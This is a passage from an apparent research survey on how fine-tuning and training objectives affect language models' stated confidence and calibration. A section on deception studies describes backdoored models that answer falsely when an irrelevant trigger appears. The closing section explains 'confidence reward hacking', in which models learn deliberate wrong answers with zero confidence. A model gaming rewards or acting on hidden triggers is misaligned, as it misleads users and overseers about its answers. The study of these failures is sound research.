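It is less clear what the probe detects. *Not One Belief* (2026) warns that a probe can learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model represents. For example, it might learn that this model usually gets questions about obscure people wrong, even if the model makes no estimate of its own reliability. Xi and colleagues' results do not rule this out. On EntityQuestions, their probe separated questions the model could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.91. The AUROC was only 0.65 when the model gave both right and wrong answers to the same question. On mathematics problems, the probe still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated.

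Probes have also distinguished right from wrong answers better than stated confidence in other studies. In *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026), Cacioli tested eight tuned models from four families. Probes separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.88 in seven of them, although the models' mean stated confidence was about 95% to 99%. Cacioli then used the probe's output as the target for fine-tuning the stated confidence.

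*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found a smaller difference in calibration between the probe and stated confidence in EF-8B, a model that predicts real events. The probe's ECE was 4.4 points, and that of stated confidence was 9.3. Nearly all of the excess came from forecasts with high stated confidence. Those stated at 93% were correct 70% of the time, and those at 75% only 44%. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes are generally better calibrated when they read the hidden state after the model has worked out a solution than before, so some of the signal develops while the model answers.

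### The components that write a high number

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce the high confidence number in *Wired for Overconfidence*. A language model passes its hidden state through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP block, which transforms the information at each position. The heads and the MLP block add their outputs to the hidden state.

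The researchers had the tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B answer factual questions and, in a second step, rate their confidence from 0 to 99. Whenever an answer was wrong, they copied the conversation and replaced only that answer with the correct one. They measured the model's preference for high ratings as the average logit of six high numbers, such as 90, minus that of six low ones, such as 10. They selected the cases where the correct answer sharply reduced this preference and estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the change.

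A small part of each network accounted for most of the preference for high ratings. Qwen has more than 500,000 possible connections between components and Llama almost 700,000, but cutting the 3,000 most important connections removed 74% to 79% of it. Eight of the ten most important components were the same on all three question sets for Qwen, and seven were for Llama. The components that mattered individually were mostly in the middle and later layers. In tests with substituted answers, they responded to whatever answer the model had committed to, largely regardless of whether it was correct.

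Zhao and colleagues edited the ten top components as the model generated its rating, in order to lower the ratings. In *mean ablation*, they replaced each component's output with its average from the conversations containing the correct answer. In *steering*, they subtracted part of the average difference between the two versions of the conversation. On PopQA, which has many questions about little-known subjects, the best settings lowered ECE from 49.2 points to 11.1 for Qwen and from 57.0 to 1.8 for Llama. On MMLU, they lowered it by only about 33% for Qwen and 57% for Llama.

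These gains are weaker evidence of a hidden accuracy signal than they look. The models were extremely overconfident on PopQA, so lowering every rating would have improved calibration even if the new ratings contained no information about which answers were right. Llama's best ECE came with a Brier score of 0.161. A model that was right 20% of the time and stated 20% confidence for every answer would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.16. Milder steering gave Llama a worse ECE (6.3 points) but a better Brier score (0.146), probably because it preserved more of the differences in confidence between answers.

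Zhao and colleagues searched for the components using only errors where the model rated its own wrong answer well above the correct one, so they may have found what makes a model favour its own answer. That may not be the same as what makes it overconfident in general.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

Models state more confidence in their own answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave six tuned models the same answers to MMLU questions, once in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written them, and once in the user's turn. Stated confidence averaged 18.1 percentage points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn. The difference ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35.4 for Qwen3 30B. The average difference was 10.1 points on school mathematics problems and 8.0 on TruthfulQA. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the only closed model they tested, the difference on MMLU was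 11.2 points.

An answer is equally likely to be right whether it appears in the user's turn or the model's, so at least part of a high stated confidence comes from something other than the evidence for the answer. Models' tendency to agree with users can't explain why confidence is higher for answers in the model's own turn, since it would raise confidence in the user's answers instead. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model implicitly trusts its own answer because it would otherwise have written a different one. The wording may also contribute, since the request for a percentage referred to "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

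Their remedy is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking the model for its confidence. This lowered the ECE of stated percentages by 17.9 points on average, which is most of the 22-point difference they had found between base models and tuned models in normal chat format. The models were still inconsistent. Their average confidence in the four options of a question, only one of which could be right, added up to between 135% and 243%, depending on how the researchers measured it.

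In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) sampled up to 30 answers per question from tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They then compared the probabilities that the model gave to each confidence rating after different answers to the same question. For most pairs of answers, the two distributions were nearly identical. They conclude that stated confidence hardly depends on the answer and that this is a main cause of overconfidence.

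The test does not fully support the second conclusion. A model that rates everything 9 out of 10 will also produce nearly identical distributions, whatever the reason for its high ratings. Some of the 30 samples may also have been rewordings of the same answer, which should get the same confidence.

Their training method tests the explanation more directly. It takes questions that the model can answer, pairs each right answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model, and trains the model to rate the right one higher. The table compares this method with ConfTuner, an earlier one that trains the model's stated confidence using a version of the Brier score but doesn't specifically make that confidence depend on the answer.

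| Model and benchmark | ECE, before → ADVICE | AUROC, before → ADVICE | AUROC with ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 16.9 → 10.4 | 0.56 → 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 26.9 → 8.6 | 0.51 → 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 32.8 → 14.5 | 0.52 → 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 35.3 → 28.7 | 0.52 → 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-9B, TriviaQA | 21.9 → 6.2 | 0.53 → 0.77 | 0.83 |
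| Gemma-2-9B, MMLU | 21.0 → 5.6 | 0.50 → 0.66 | 0.76 |

The models were trained only on TriviaQA, so the gains on MMLU show that they had learned more than which trivia answers were right. Just telling Gemma to consider its answer lowered its ECE on TriviaQA only from 21.9 points to 21.4. But ConfTuner ranked the answers of two of the three models better than ADVICE did, so pairing right and wrong answers isn't the only way to make stated confidence informative.

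Stated confidence also sometimes depends on the answer. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, replacing a wrong answer with the right one raised confidence in some cases, lowered it in others and had little effect in the rest. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, found that models compute a confidence signal while answering, store it at positions next to the answer and retrieve it when asked for a number. The stored signal explained differences in stated confidence that the token probabilities did not. If these findings hold, a model does assess its answer, but it may be assessing something other than correctness.

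*Not One Belief* describes another experiment by Kumaran, in which models answered questions, stated their confidence and later decided whether to commit to the answer or abstain. Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. A stated confidence of "95%" may therefore be a fairly accurate report that the model will stand by its answer. If so, the model isn't misreporting its uncertainty, because the number isn't an estimate of accuracy.

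### Evidence that tuning removes the signal

The view also requires the signal to survive fine-tuning, and *The Alignment Paradox* has evidence that some of it doesn't. Huang and colleagues measured *semantic entropy*, the spread of meanings across repeated samples. After tuning, it almost stopped separating right answers from wrong ones, and its AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.51. When a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its samples contain no sign of doubt that it could report. However, the researchers concentrated their sampling on near-certain errors, and if the AUROC covers only near-certain answers, that selection would itself leave little spread to measure.

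Attempts to catch these errors without retraining mostly failed. On 4,422 questions, the tuned version of Llama-3-8B gave 324 wrong answers with near certainty. Taking ten samples and checking their agreement removed 6.8% of these errors, and rejecting answers with high entropy removed 4.8%. Both methods kept at least 97% of the right answers. An instruction to express uncertainty removed 5.6% of the errors but also removed about a third of the right answers. If tuned models only needed encouragement to report their doubts, this instruction should have been better at separating wrong answers from right ones.

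Huang and colleagues also looked for signs of doubt inside the model. They used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final step to the hidden state of an earlier layer to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there. Through roughly the first 85% of the layers, the leading token was at most 0.3 logits ahead of the next. Its lead then grew to more than 4 logits within three layers. The pattern was almost the same for right and wrong answers, which the researchers interpret to mean that there is no early warning signal.

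That interpretation is too strong, because both groups were selected for a final probability of at least 0.95. The rare near-certain errors of base models showed the same late surge, so the pattern is common to near-certain answers and not specific to tuned models. In addition, the logit lens shows only what a hidden state implies about the next token, and a probe may find other information in the same state.

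The correct token ranked first in 94.4% of cases when the model was right, but in only 3.8% when a tuned model was wrong. In more than a third of those errors, it ranked below fiftieth. Probes on the intermediate layers also found no trace of the correct answer. Near-certain errors therefore don't usually come from a model that encodes the right answer but outputs another. But a model can lack the answer and still encode that the question is unfamiliar, which is the signal that Xi and colleagues' probe seems to detect.

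Tuning may thus remove signs of uncertainty from a model's repeated answers while leaving them in its hidden state. The two results are hard to compare directly because the studies used mostly different questions. Xi and colleagues' models also reasoned before answering, which can make repeated answers vary more.

### The same separation in base models

Fine-tuning can only have broken the connection between accuracy and stated confidence if that connection exists in base models. Miao and Ungar found very little of it there. They estimated accuracy on each question from 50 attempts, then fitted one probe to predict that accuracy and another to predict stated confidence. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy. But the two probes' weights pointed in almost perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer,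 where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so the probes appear to use unrelated features. Their outputs could still be correlated, since different features can occur together. The researchers also compared groups of ten directions for each quantity and again found little more overlap than chance would produce. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, by Ji, Yu and colleagues, reports a similar separation for wording. A single direction in the hidden state controls how uncertain a model sounds, and it correlates only moderately with the uncertainty in the meaning of the model's answers.

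Miao and Ungar also tested whether directions from base models could change the confidence that tuned models state. They gave each base model the same questions with eleven different notes that encouraged high or low confidence, and calculated the average difference in hidden state between high and low ratings. They then added or subtracted a multiple of this difference while the corresponding tuned model stated its confidence.

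| Tuned model | Confidence with strong negative steering | Mild negative steering | No steering | Strong positive steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 86.5% | 88.4% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.4% | 85.8% | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.6% | 50.0% | 63.2% | 90.2% |

The base model's confidence direction still works after tuning. Miao and Ungar take this as a sign that tuned models have kept the accuracy signal but fail to use it when they state their confidence. But the direction came from prompts that encouraged confidence or caution, so it controls how confident the model sounds. Its survival doesn't show that the accuracy signal also survived.

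Their calibration gains come from a second procedure, which uses the accuracy probe to set a target for each question and then steers the stated confidence towards it. On competition mathematics problems, this reduced ECE from 14.9 points to 3.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral-7B and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. The results are listed under the base models' names, so they don't establish the same gains for tuned models. The procedure also averages 50 stated confidences per question, which the model gives without solving the problem.

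Miao and Ungar avoided asking for a solution and a confidence rating together because that changed the relation between the model's confidence and accuracy signals. When the prompt asked only for confidence, the directions for the two signals had a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When the prompt also asked for a solution, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. They attribute this to the reasoning process, but they recorded the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the request itself must have been enough to cause the change.

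If the confidence that base models state is already unrelated to their accuracy, fine-tuning could cause overconfidence just by raising the number they usually give. The experiments on tuned models can't show whether this happens. Zhao and colleagues, Seo and colleagues, and Xi and colleagues located faults in how tuned models state confidence, but they didn't test whether the same faults existed before tuning. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' comparison depends on the assistant's turn, a format that models learn in fine-tuning, but a researcher could give a base model the same dialogue as plain text. Zhang and colleagues, who compared stated confidence with answer probability in 30 models, also describe their analysis as diagnostic and not causal.

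Zhao and colleagues propose following the components through successive training checkpoints. Fitting an accuracy probe at each checkpoint would also show whether the model's internal signal of its accuracy changes. If the probe's AUROC held steady while stated confidence rose, tuning would have changed only the report. If the AUROC fell, better reporting could recover only part of the signal the base model had.

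## Whether supervised fine-tuning inflates confidence or repairs it

The explanations differ most over supervised fine-tuning (SFT). If hard labels cause the rise in confidence, SFT should be enough to produce it. If reward training causes the rise, SFT should leave calibration roughly unchanged, and might even undo earlier damage. Earlier results are mixed. SFT usually worsened the calibration of base models in Huang, Lu and colleagues' multilingual tests, but a short round of it restored the calibration of Xiao and colleagues' preference-tuned models.

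### Why likelihood training should remove simple errors

Nakkiran and colleagues offer a theory of why a model that has only learnt to predict text should have well-calibrated sampling agreement, even though its loss is not defined in terms of an answer's meaning. Suppose that, on a large group of questions, the model gives its most common answer to each question 70% of the time, but that answer is right for only 60% of the questions. The model could then lower its loss by making every wording of that answer slightly less likely whenever its confidence is 70%. A well-trained model should have no such easy improvement left.

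The size of the improvement is simple to work out. Let q be the model's confidence in its most common answer and a the accuracy of that answer. Multiply the probability of every wording of the answer by e^τ, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to one. The average loss per question changes by

$$\Delta L(\tau) = \log(1 - q + q e^{\tau}) - a\tau$$

At τ = 0 the slope of the loss is q − a, so a small adjustment in the right direction lowers the loss unless confidence equals accuracy. In the example, the best τ is about −0.44, which lowers confidence in the answer to 60% and reduces the loss by about 0.023 nats per question. If the gap were two points instead of ten, the reduction would be less than 0.001 nats, so correcting small errors reduces the training loss very little.

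Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model's sampling agreement is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind, based only on the model's confidence, would lower its loss.

The proof doesn't show that training will find the adjustment. To conclude that it will, the paper assumes that a base model has already learnt whatever improvements are easy for it to learn. It argues that this adjustment is easy if the model can predict from the question alone how often it will give each answer, even if it doesn't know which answer is right. The model may need that prediction before it starts writing, because it writes one token at a time and making "Paris" less likely as a final answer may require changing the first word.

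The theory predicts that models trained with the cross-entropy loss will be calibrated on questions like those in their training text, provided they can predict their own answers. SFT uses that loss. Reinforcement learning and DPO don't, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration after them, but it doesn't predict overconfidence either. Written reasoning can also stop the mechanism from working, because a model often can't predict the result of a long calculation before starting it.

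### How the predictions fared

The researchers ran more than 650 tests on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, sampling 50 replies to each trivia or mathematics question. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, whether in a word or a sentence, and larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones. Tuned models were often overconfident. Base models became underconfident when they reasoned in writing about mathematics. On school problems, their most common answer was almost always right but often made up a much smaller share of the samples than its accuracy warranted.

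To test the idea of foresight directly, they also trained small LoRA adapters for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict each model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. The adapters did worst where the model reasoned in writing and where the smallest model answered in full sentences, and calibration was also poor in those cases. The test covers only 15 combinations on one mathematics dataset, but the agreement is more impressive because the test predicts miscalibration without using any correct answers.

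There is less evidence on SFT itself. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base version of Mistral-7B with two Zephyr models built from it, one after SFT and one after SFT and DPO. The DPO model was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Huang, Li and colleagues had found that the entropy of the first token fell sharply after SFT alone in a Mistral-to-Zephyr lineage. SFT may therefore make a model more confident about how to begin a reply without making it overconfident about what the reply means.

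The conditions are also harder to meet in SFT than in pretraining. The relevant loss is on new text, not the training examples. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that image classifiers are often overconfident because developers keep training them after their loss on new images starts to rise, as long as accuracy keeps improving. Language-model developers usually stop pretraining before that point, but fine-tuning that continues until the model memorises its examples can undo the calibration in the same way.

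### Three methods on the same questions

Xie and colleagues tested the predicted difference between methods by training one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, separately with SFT, GRPO and DPO. The training data came from the same benchmarks as the test questions. On four classification tasks, they measured the probability the model assigned to its answer. On school mathematics and trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The table gives averages over seven tests.

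| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 16.3 points | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 3.4 points | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 13.5 points | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 11.7 points | 0.785 |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the calibration error. Xie and colleagues say that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but expected calibration error (ECE) fell slightly under both, which they attribute to better accuracy. Only DPO made the model worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

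In their results by confidence group, the starting model's average confidence on BoolQ was 99.4% and its accuracy was 84.4%. GRPO and DPO both raised average confidence to 99.7%. SFT lowered it to 89.1%, almost exactly the model's new accuracy of 89.3%.

On trivia without supporting documents, however, GRPO lowered the model's average confidence from 72% to 50%, while its accuracy stayed at 54%. The model had become nearly certain that almost every answer was either right or wrong, even though its average confidence looked reasonable. It gave "Yes" a probability of about 1% in a group of answers that were right 44% of the time, and 96% in the next group, where 67% were right. The reward account predicts this, because a pass-or-fail reward favours always giving the likelier verdict. The KL penalty was also very weak, with β at 0.001.

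SFT succeeded under good conditions that ordinary instruction data rarely offers. Xie and colleagues included questions about whether an answer was correct, and showed the model both right and wrong solutions. On those tasks, SFT trained the same probability they later measured, using the solution's actual correctness as the label. On the classification tasks, it trained the probabilities of the labels directly. Training ran for 1,600 steps of 32 examples each, only about one and a half passes through the 35,000 examples, so the model had little opportunity to memorise them.

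The starting model had also been through GRPO, so the trial shows that SFT can repair an overconfident model but doesn't show that SFT would keep a calibrated model calibrated. The trial also can't show that GRPO or DPO causes overconfidence, because the starting model was already 99.4% confident and its confidence had almost no room to rise.

Even the repair depended on whose solutions the model learnt from. When Xie and colleagues trained it on the mathematics dataset's worked solutions, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%, but training it on correct solutions it had written itself raised accuracy to 94.6%.

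The repaired confidence was useful for deciding when to look up documents. Xie and colleagues built a system that does so when the model's confidence in a trivia answer is below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions looked up from 1.6% to 83.5% for the SFT model. For the starting model, whose confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1, the share rose only from 25.0% to 30.6%.

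### Confidence after written reasoning

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues compared SFT with GRPO without any questions about correctness. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 500 everyday-knowledge questions or on 500 prompts to classify as safe or unsafe. They tested each model on the same dataset and on a related one it hadn't seen. The table shows the ECE of answer probability in percentage points, averaged over the three sizes. The last column gives results for their own variant of GRPO, explained below.

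| Test set | Before training | SFT | GRPO | Modified GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (trained on) | 22.6 | 7.4 | 18.7 | 13.1 |
| OpenBookQA (related) | 12.3 | 4.6 | 7.7 | 3.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation (trained on) | 19.3 | 4.2 | 11.3 | 7.6 |
| XSTest (related) | 18.9 | 9.0 | 15.3 | 10.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered expected calibration error in all twelve combinations of model and test set, so correct labels alone can repair calibration. GRPO made the models about three percentage points more accurate than supervised fine-tuning did, but their confidence remained close to 100%.

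The comparison has a large confound, because the SFT models answered immediately while the GRPO models reasoned in writing first. When Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 replies to each question from the starting models, the final answer had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to almost 100% of the replies. They then replaced the reasoning before an answer with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. The models switched to the new answer in 92% to 100% of cases and again gave it a probability close to 1. So after written reasoning, the answer's probability mostly reflects what the reasoning concluded, not how likely the conclusion is to be true.

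Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that GRPO can't improve calibration because the starting model produces no calibrated replies to reinforce. But a wider range of stated confidence in those replies wouldn't improve calibration by itself, since the reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

One remedy trains the reasoning with GRPO as usual but applies a cross-entropy loss to the answer token. If the answer is right, the target is 100% for that answer. If it is wrong, the target is an equal probability for every option, so that the model becomes less certain without switching to an answer its reasoning doesn't support. This lowered ECE compared with ordinary GRPO in all twelve cases, and accuracy fell by at most 2.7 points.

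SFT still had the lower ECE in nine of the twelve. The targets may explain part of this. If the model can't tell which of its answers are wrong and is right with probability p, the average target for its chosen answer among K options is

$$p + \frac{1-p}{K}$$

With two options and an accuracy of 88%, the average target is 94%, which is six points too high. Under ordinary SFT it would be 88%. The remedy therefore reduces overconfidence, but the targets it sets are not exactly calibrated.

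### Which answers get more confidence

A fair comparison of the methods requires models that all reason before answering. Li, Du and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems with SFT, on-policy distillation and GRPO. A larger reasoning model wrote the correct solutions for SFT and was the teacher for distillation, while GRPO rewarded correct final answers.

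They measured how concentrated the next-token distribution was at each point, then tested whether this confidence helped identify solvable problems and correct solutions. They didn't compare average confidence with accuracy, so the results show how well confidence ranks problems and solutions, not whether the model is overconfident. The table's second column shows how well confidence before any reasoning predicted whether the model would solve the problem. The last two columns show accuracy when the answer was chosen by a vote among the model's sampled solutions, with and without a confidence filter.

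| Model | AUROC before reasoning | Vote among all solutions | Vote among the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| GRPO | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before reasoning, the GRPO model tended to be more confident about the problems it would fail. After reasoning, its confidence was the best guide to which solutions were right. The distilled model's confidence was useful at the start but misleading later, when the model became more confident in its wrong solutions than in its right ones. The SFT model's confidence gave the clearest signal for abandoning poor solutions partway through. On the 2024 AIME competition problems, stopping low-confidence attempts raised accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9% while using 30% of the tokens.

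These differences need larger tests, because AIME 2024 is small but counts as much as each of the other benchmarks in the averages. Li and colleagues also found that using confidence from only part of each solution further improved the GRPO model's filtered vote, but they chose those parts by looking at AIME 2024, one of the four test sets.

Even so, the results make it hard to say simply that SFT preserves information about correctness and reward training destroys it. They also seem at odds with Jin and colleagues' finding that GRPO narrowed the difference in log-probability between right and wrong responses. But the two studies used different models and different measures of confidence, and a narrower difference can still rank answers well if confidence varies little among the right responses and among the wrong ones.

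### What the 216 configurations measured

The largest study of SFT, *Confident in a Confidence Score*, seems to show that SFT worsens calibration about as often as it improves it. The study covers six models, three tasks and twelve confidence scores, making 216 configurations. Calibration worsened after SFT in 112 of them, 43 significantly, and improved in 104, 47 significantly.

The study uses "calibration" to mean how well confidence separates good outputs from bad ones. Its measure, the prediction-rejection ratio, depends only on the order of the scores, as AUROC does, so it can't show whether a model is overconfident.

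The even split also seems to come largely from how the scores are defined. Some scores, such as average token probability, rise with confidence, while others, such as entropy, fall, and the results keep those opposite signs. When BART, a small older model, became better at ranking its translations, its result for token probability improved by 0.209 and its result for entropy "worsened" by 0.208, so the same improvement counted as both a success and a failure. With both kinds of score in the set, one would expect a roughly even split even if SFT nearly always changed the ranking in the same direction.

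The results are clearer for token probability alone, which ranked outputs better after SFT in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task. Four of the five declines were on mathematics, including a drop of 0.467 for BART. These comparisons are hard to interpret, however, because some models' outputs before SFT weren't really attempts at the task. Between the first and last epochs, the ranking improved in 15 of the 18 combinations, usually slightly.

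Confidence, measured as the average log-probability of the tokens, rose from one epoch to the next in 51% to 68% of test outputs across the 18 combinations of model and task. Many of these outputs had not improved in quality. On the question-answering task, Llama-3.1-8B became more confident in 53% of its outputs per epoch, but only 8% of outputs rose in both confidence and quality.

The study therefore supports the claim that SFT tends to raise token probabilities, but offers little evidence that it randomly damages calibration. The probabilities may rise because the outputs become more like the training text. On some datasets, outputs closer to that text had slightly higher confidence, whether or not they were right. Familiar wording could raise token probabilities without raising the model's confidence in the answer itself.

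### Fine-tuning without confidence reports

None of these trials measured confidence that the model stated as a percentage. The best way to test the effect on stated confidence is to fine-tune a model on data containing no confidence figures and ask for its confidence before and after. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-32B in *Confidently Deceptive*, a study of deception. They used SFT on nearly 22,000 scenarios involving ethical choices, with the unethical option as the target answer. The examples contained no confidence reports or instructions to deceive.

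The researchers asked the model for two figures. *Belief* was how likely the model thought its answer was to be true, which corresponds to stated confidence in the usual sense. *Commitment* was how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged. On two deception benchmarks they hadn't used for training, average commitment rose by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, while belief hardly changed. The share of answers with commitment of at least 85 rose from 5% to 40% on one benchmark and from 8% to 37% on the other.

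SFT can thus raise a confidence figure even when its training data contains no such figures. The figure that rose measured the model's readiness to defend an answer, not the stated chance that the answer was true. The question "How confident are you?" could elicit either, so a study that uses it might report a rise in stated confidence when the model's assessment of the facts has not changed.

The comparison covers only questions that the model answered deceptively both before and after training. The model may have treated many of these answers as false from the start, in which case there would be little reason to expect its stated belief in them to rise. Asad and colleagues also didn't train a comparison model on the ethical options, so the higher commitment may come from the content of the examples rather than from SFT in general.

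Their tests of other models show that belief can be high for answers that fine-tuning has made wrong. They used published models trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. When the trigger was present, versions of Gemma and Qwen stated an average belief of 84% and 87%, respectively, in their false answers. The researchers didn't measure belief in the same answers before that training, so we don't know how much it rose, if at all.

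### Why the trials disagree

The trials differ in where the model started, what it learnt from, how the researchers measured confidence and how much the test differed from the training data. The table includes two studies from earlier sections.

| Study | Starting model | Data for SFT | Measure | Test questions | Result of SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Lu and colleagues | Base | General instructions | Answer probability | Exam questions in many languages | ECE rose in all six GlobalMMLU runs, with exceptions on MMLU-ProX |
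| Nakkiran and colleagues | Base | General instructions | Sampling agreement | Trivia and mathematics | Better calibrated than after DPO |
| Xiao and colleagues | Preference-tuned | Correct letters | Answer probability | Same datasets, and one other | ECE fell |
| Xie and colleagues | Tuned, including by GRPO | Correct answers and judgements of correctness | Answer probability, and "Yes" against "No" | Same datasets | ECE fell by about four-fifths |
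| Yaldiz and colleagues | Already near 100% | Correct labels | Answer probability | Same and related datasets | ECE fell in all twelve cases |
| *Confident in a Confidence Score* | Mixed | Translations and answers | Token probability | Mostly the same tasks | Probability rose for most outputs |
| Asad and colleagues | Tuned | Unethical choices | Stated belief and commitment | Other benchmarks | Belief steady, commitment up |

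Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences between the starting models. SFT on labelled questions moves answer probability towards the frequency of right answers, as the theory predicts. If a model starts with 99% confidence and 84% accuracy, this shift looks like a repair. If the base model is already calibrated, SFT can only preserve its calibration or worsen it.

That alone doesn't explain why SFT made base models overconfident on exams. General instruction data contains few exam questions, so training on it does little to directly constrain the probabilities of exam answers. A model that becomes more certain on instruction data may also become more certain on exam questions, without the examples that would correct it. Label smoothing prevented much of the rise in confidence, which suggests that the hard targets contribute to it.

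The examples also have to include questions that the model would get wrong. When nearly all the examples were successes, as in Wang and colleagues' sets of known questions and Cacioli's filtered data, confidence stayed high or rose. Xie and colleagues also kept only correct solutions for mathematics and trivia, but they added wrong solutions labelled as wrong. The two groups that trained on benchmark labels kept the difficult questions. In all these cases, evidence of the model's own errors lowers confidence, and the loss can reflect those errors only if they are in the data.

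SFT can still improve calibration on data that differs from the training data, but the improvement tends to be smaller. In Yaldiz and colleagues' safety tests, the average ECE after SFT was 4.2 points on the training dataset and 9.0 on the related one, which was still less than half its value before training. Both datasets used the same two labels, though, so they differed much less than chat instructions differ from an exam in Yoruba.

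How the choice of confidence measure affects the results is harder to settle, because no study here trained the same base model separately with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning and recorded answer probability, sampling agreement and stated confidence each time. It therefore remains possible that SFT raises token probabilities while leaving the distribution of meanings calibrated, and that stated confidence follows neither.

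The claim that almost any fine-tuning makes models more confident is therefore reasonable for answer probability when developers train a base model on general instruction data and with rewards. It doesn't always hold, because training on correct labels for suitable questions reliably lowers the confidence of models that start out overconfident. The evidence that fine-tuning raises stated confidence comes mainly from comparisons of released models. The one trial here that left confidence reports out of the training data found no appreciable rise in the stated chance of being right.

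## Training objectives that score stated confidence

Almost none of the training described so far compared a stated percentage with whether the answer was correct, so models received no penalty for an unjustified "99%". Since 2025, several groups have added a term to the training objective that penalizes such errors. Their experiments test whether this keeps stated confidence calibrated, and how far the calibration extends beyond the training questions.

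### A price for a false "99%"

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a team at MIT introduced *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, writes a short analysis of its own uncertainty and ends with a confidence q. Let z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is correctness minus the squared error of the stated confidence:

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

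For an answer with probability p of being right, the squared error averages p(1−p) + (q−p)², as in the Brier score. The average reward is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

If a model has a 60% chance of being right, it earns an average reward of 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20 by stating 100% confidence and 0.36 by stating 60%. A model that states its actual chance of being right, p, earns p² on average, so the reward also favours the answer more likely to be right. If answer B has a 60% chance of being right and answer C has a 40% chance, the model earns an average of 0.36 for choosing B and 0.16 for choosing C.

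### Scores that pay for wrong answers

If a model is trained only to minimize the squared error between its stated confidence and whether its answer is correct, it can get a perfect score by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence. Adding a bonus for correct answers prevents this only if the bonus is large enough compared with the penalty.

Tan, Lin and colleagues call this kind of cheating "confidence reward hacking" in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct under various rewards on a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied texts, with some of the texts removed. The table's middle columns give the average reward for an honest attempt, calculated from the formulas. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero in every row.

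| Reward | Honest attempt, 60% chance | Honest attempt, 30% chance | Accuracy, easy questions | Accuracy, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 0.60 | 0.30 | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error (RLCR) | 0.36 | 0.09 | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 0.12 | −0.12 | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | −0.07 | −0.31 | 20.2% | 2.0% |
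| Squared error alone | −0.24 | −0.21 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Accuracy fell under the rewards that can favor wrong answers, with the largest proportional drop on hard questions. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Under the log score, a deliberate error earns a higher expected reward on any question where the model has less than a 65% chance of answering correctly; under the doubled squared error, the threshold is 50%.

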